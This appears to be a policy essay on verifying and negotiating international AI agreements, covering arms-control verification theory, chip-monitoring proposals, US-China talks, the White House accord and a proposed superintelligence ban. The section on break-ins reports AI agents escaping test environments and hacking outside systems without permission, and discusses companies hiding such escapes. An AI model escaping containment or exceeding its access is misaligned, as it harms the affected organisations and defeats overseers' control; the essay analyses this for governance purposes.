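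Suppose S is 10, k is 1 and λ is 10%. If G is 50, inspectors need at least a 33% chance of catching a violation in each round. If G is 100, they need at least 89%. Suppose also that inspections good enough to catch more than 60% of violations would reveal so much that the other side would rather attack than keep the agreement. Then an agreement is possible if G is 50 but not if G is 100.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed nothing of military value beyond whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, even if cheating could bring a decisive advantage. With perfect inspections, a country would learn of a violation at once and could respond just as well as if there had been no agreement, so it would not need to trust its rival's intentions. That answers half of David Sacks's complaint that the United States can neither trust China nor verify what it does.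 Verification remains a problem, because the more a country could gain by cheating, the closer to perfect the inspections must be.

The evidence comes from arms races that account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, countries could limit battleships without inspectors because spies and newspapers would notice anyone building one. Aircraft were harder to limit because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused the necessary inspections, partly because they would have shown how weak its forces were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty worried would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard". France relied on a British promise of protection, and might have stopped believing it if that weakness had been exposed.

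Iraq had ended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it hoped to restart them later. But it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam therefore had good reason to keep inspectors out even when he had no weapons to hide. American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

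Coe and Vaynman think that more thorough inspections would have prevented the war if they had not endangered Saddam, but that is less certain. They point out that American investigators searched Iraq thoroughly afterwards, but those investigators had the backing of an occupying army. Some American officials also wanted to remove Saddam whatever weapons he had.

In the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to check compliance while protecting military secrets. The United States had first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it didn't want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The final treaty allowed permanent monitoring of only one missile plant in each country. At the Soviet plant, American inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without learning the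 technical details of the permitted ones.

### Checking chips without seeing the model

A frontier data centre contains secrets valuable to rivals, including the models and the methods behind them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones and when it is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems. In a single day, the same chips can serve office workers and help plan air strikes.

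Several proposals aim to do for chips what the sensor did for missiles. In general, a company would record the work its chips do and give inspectors a digital fingerprint of that record, a short code that would no longer match if anyone later changed the record. Inspectors would pick parts of the record at random. A sealed computer that both countries had examined would repeat the work in those parts and report only whether it matched the record and stayed within the limit, so the inspectors would never see the model.

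Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think privacy-preserving methods of this kind could make some agreements workable. They are much less hopeful about inspecting AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where the political obstacles are severe. Baker and colleagues note that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools for data centres, and MIRI warns that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures now.

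A neutral organisation could also check whether the rivals were complying. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a secretariat, run jointly by the parties, that would receive limited records of how data centres use their chips and compare them with chip inventories. It would ask for closer access only if the two did not match. Coe and Vaynman also favour third-party monitors, but each government would have to believe that the other had not infiltrated the secretariat, the way the CIA infiltrated the inspectors in Iraq.

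Under the same plan, the parties would agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and what its consequences would be. North Korea's neighbours and the United States spent years arguing about how to respond after inspectors had found evidence of cheating.

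## What has cooperation on AI achieved so far?

If the older cases are a guide, governments should find an AI agreement harder to reach the more a country could gain by breaking it. Most of the record since 2023 fits this. Governments have agreed on general principles, on testing AI models together and on warning one another about accidents. But these agreements carry no formal penalties, and no agreement limits how powerful an AI system the United States or China may build.

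### Principles, tests and warnings

In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union declared that the most capable AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. The United States and China both signed. The signatories promised to keep working together but took on no specific duties that could be checked or violated. In 2024 the United States, Britain and the European Union signed the first binding treaty on AI, a Council of Europe convention on human rights and democracy. Its members report on their own compliance, and it exempts national security.

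Some governments have also set up institutes to test AI models, and in November 2024 ten of them, including the United States, formed a network. Britain now manages it, and the other members include Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, according to The Korea Times. The institutes develop tests together and compare results. A member that left would lose access to the others' methods and gain very little, much like a country leaving the telegraph union. China is not a member. The institutes also depend largely on companies to let them test unreleased models.

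The United States and China began separate talks in 2026. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they added a channel for reporting serious AI incidents to each other. Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

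Each government would want a warning if an AI system escaped in the other country, but might prefer to hide an escape in its own. Soviet officials could not hide Chernobyl for long because the fallout reached Sweden. An escaped AI system might leave no such evidence, or other countries might mistake its activity for ordinary hacking. A government that kept quiet would lose little unless someone found out.

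Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count under the US-China channel or what the two sides would tell each other. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, pointed out that most governments have no AI department to call (ABP Live, *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*).

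### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

Neither power wants terrorists to have an AI model that can hack into banks, so the protocol that Bessent announced in May should be fairly easy to agree on in principle. It would be harder to carry out, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone, including terrorists, to download. An effective protocol would require them to give up this practice, which has won them users around the world.

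Acting alone, the United States has done more to restrict the spread of AI. In June 2026 it used export controls to bar foreigners from two powerful Anthropic models, and the company could comply only by turning them off for everyone. Anthropic noted that the flagged vulnerability could already be reproduced in rival systems, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*. Restricting one country's companies achieves little if other companies' models can do the same things.

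Washington also restricts chip sales to China and has kept the subject out of the AI talks. Greer called the chips the "crown jewels of American technology". Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. According to TAG24, Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told the news agency AFP that separate meetings on chips might improve the atmosphere of the AI talks. Separate meetings might help, but a limit on frontier AI would probably have to cover chips, since those are what inspectors can count.

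### Human control of weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, and they set no penalty for breaking the promise. But both governments have good reason to keep it, because letting software launch their missiles could start a nuclear war by mistake. Soviet engineers considered a fully automatic system for retaliating after a surprise attack, but the one they put into service in 1985, Perimeter, left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

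In the Australian Institute of International Affairs article, Muhammad Amir extends this reasoning to all lethal force. He argues that a country can require human approval without trusting its rivals, because an army whose weapons escalate without permission endangers itself first. His argument is convincing for nuclear weapons but less so for drones, because a drone that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't, and an enemy can jam its link to the operator. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries do.

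Trump and Xi may have extended the nuclear promise when they met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this. Chinese state media quoted a vaguer statement from Xi, that AI should always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Either country could break an unwritten agreement and deny having made it.

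Diplomats in Geneva have moved much more slowly on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. In November 2026, after 13 years of talks, they agreed to spend two more years drafting rules. Until the drafting is done, there are no new rules for countries to follow or inspectors to check. A group of experts will recommend whether the rules should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

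Most governments wanted more than an extension of the U.N. talks on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 countries had backed a call to negotiate an agreement. But the talks take place under a convention whose 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. If each member had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, they would all agree 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, the objections come from the countries with the most to lose. Activists blame Russia and the United States, which want fewer limits on developing these weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

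The majority could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 after disappointing talks under the same convention. More than 160 countries joined the landmine treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025, during Russia's war in Ukraine, that they would leave it.

### Companies that promise to police themselves

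DuPont influenced the Montreal Protocol, but governments negotiated and signed it. Private companies build the most powerful AI systems and know far more about them than governments do, so a president who promises to limit AI has to be able to control these companies. The companies also compete fiercely for customers, investors and staff, so one that wants to be careful has to worry about its competitors.

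On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Each company promised to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. Each also promised to hire an outside auditor and to put an independent committee of its board in charge of fixing any problems.

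The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). In December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. But they set no date for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

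A company that can choose its own auditor may choose a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". A company that broke it could lose customers' trust, and other companies might fear that Congress would respond with a law. The accord raises that possibility, but Trump has resisted new rules, so the threat is weak for now. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

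Amodei had called earlier that month for industry and government to slow frontier AI development together, and other industry leaders quickly agreed. But companies that agree to slow down may be breaking competition law. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown.

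Competition law is meant to stop rivals from jointly holding back better products, and a joint pause would do that, whatever the reason for it. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. A law that set the same limits for every company would mostly avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement.

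### What biologists did at Asilomar

Scientists have held back voluntarily before. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists asked researchers everywhere to stop certain work with *recombinant DNA*, which combines genes from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

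In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to continue research that combined DNA from different organisms. They agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter precautions for riskier work, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and to keep postponing the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these conclusions into rules for the research it funded, so a laboratory that broke them could lose its grants.

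Scientists kept to the pause partly because they gave up little by doing so. It covered only some experiments, and they could see how it would end. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most of those depended on public money. A biologist who broke the pause might have published first, but could not have stopped others from catching up.

The prospect of profit put pressure on the NIH rules almost immediately. By 1977 several teams were racing to make bacteria produce insulin, and researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They said they destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved carrier. The rules did not bind companies that took no public money, although most companies followed them.

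Security concerns put much more strain on the restraint that scientists agreed to at Asilomar. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building a germ weapons programme around genetic engineering, and the scientists' agreement did not restrain the Soviet army.

AI companies face both kinds of pressure at once. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more independent. Basu also describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Trump said at the signing that the race would have a winner and probably no second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Berg paused an experiment, but an AI company that paused could lose its investors and market position.

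Asilomar is still a useful model for how to design a pause. Biologists paused certain experiments until they had agreed on specific precautions. A company would probably accept a pause more readily if it had a similarly clear condition for restarting. A funder then enforced the biologists' rules. Governments have less financial power over AI companies, which get most of their money from investors and customers, but they could make compliance a condition of government contracts.

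### Have the break-ins worked as a warning?

In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which their models got out of their test environments, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

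These incidents had some effect. The White House accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways, and the United States and China set up their incident channel in the same month. But the response resembles the one after Chernobyl, in that governments and companies promised to watch more closely and share warnings but did not limit what anyone could build.

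The incidents lacked several features that helped past disasters lead to treaties. The cause was clear, but the damage was small, and no trusted international body existed to take charge. The most powerful government involved, the United States, also opposed binding rules. Trump has said that the country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Warnings inside companies may have had even less effect. According to a New York Times report that Basu cites, OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

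The public knows about most of these break-ins because the companies reported them, so outsiders can't be sure how many others there were. If regulators fined an AI company for every escape it disclosed, it might disclose fewer. American pilots, by contrast, can report near misses to a confidential system that protects most of them from punishment for honest mistakes, and they send in thousands of reports a month. Regulators could instead punish AI companies for concealing escapes, but only if independent inspectors had some way to discover the concealment.

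### First steps or cheap ones?

Nicolas Miailhe, who runs a forum for AI diplomacy, argues in The Korea Times that weak early steps can lead to binding rules. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer. It set no limits on chemicals and mainly gave countries common definitions and a place to compare data. Scientists reported the ozone hole within two months, and the binding Montreal Protocol followed in 1987. On this view, the institutes and the US–China dialogue are comparable early steps for AI.

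The Cold War offers some support too. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and that August they signed a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

Climate diplomacy also began with a framework. Governments signed a convention in 1992 that set no binding limits on emissions, and it led to the Kyoto Protocol. The similar first steps on ozone and climate had very different results, mainly because governments had much stronger incentives to cut CFCs than carbon dioxide.

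Steps that require little sacrifice are weak evidence of whether governments will accept steps that require a lot. Suppose, to use invented numbers, there is a 20% chance that the United States and China are willing to accept real limits on AI. The chance that they start a dialogue first is 95% if they are willing and 80% if they are not. If they do start a dialogue, the chance that they are willing rises from 20% to only 23%.

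If the two governments let each other's inspectors into their data centres, that would be much stronger evidence that they are willing to cooperate. If willing governments would do this half the time and unwilling ones only 2% of the time, seeing it happen would raise the chance that they are willing from 20% to 86%. They have done nothing like this yet. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their dispute over AI chips and export controls was still unresolved after the Shenzhen meeting. Both leaders have also resisted calls to slow down.

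So far the evidence fits the less hopeful reading better, because agreement has come only where it requires little sacrifice. But it may be too early to judge. Trump and Xi agreed to start their dialogue only in May 2026, and even the ozone negotiators needed two and a half years to get from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol.

### A treaty banning superintelligence

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wants an international ban on superintelligence. In Persuasion, he argues that governments could not use superintelligence as a weapon, because nobody knows how to control systems so much more capable than people. He concludes that no country has an interest in building it or in letting anyone else build it.

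Under Miotti's plan, the United States would ban superintelligence at home and then form a group of countries that did the same. The group would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence to deter anyone outside it from building superintelligence. Miotti thinks the group could monitor the ban by watching chipmakers and large data centres, but he warns that better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

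Miotti points to support from across American politics, including Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, who once advised Trump. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have also called for binding limits. None of these people runs a country leading the AI race. Sanctions that might deter a smaller country would be much less likely to stop the United States or China.

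Amir thinks even a narrower agreement is out of reach, a temporary slowdown that would cover only the most capable systems and start when they crossed an agreed threshold of danger. He argues that the United States would not accept a freeze if it couldn't confirm that China was keeping it, and that China would not pause while American companies were ahead. The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* made a similar case earlier, predicting that no major power would restrict itself while its adversaries kept working.

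Amir also argues that AI is too widely distributed to control. Within a year of the United States restricting chip exports, the Chinese company SMIC was making advanced chips for a Huawei phone. This is weak evidence against a treaty, because China was resisting a rival's restrictions, not breaking an agreement it had joined. Making a phone chip is also much easier than making millions of AI chips, and Bessent says Chinese chipmakers are probably still many years behind.

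Amir's point about trust is harder to answer. He is right that nobody can inspect an AI model the way they inspect a reactor. Inspectors could count chips, but neither power has agreed to let them in. If Miotti is right that no country has an interest in superintelligence, a ban would be an assurance game, and inspections might be enough to reassure both sides. But his claim holds only for governments that expect to lose control of what they build, and Trump talks about AI as a race to be won.

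A treaty banning superintelligence is therefore very unlikely while the leading governments think this way. A much worse accident or new leaders could change their views within months. But if Miotti is right about how quickly the technology is improving, a ban might by then be too hard to monitor.
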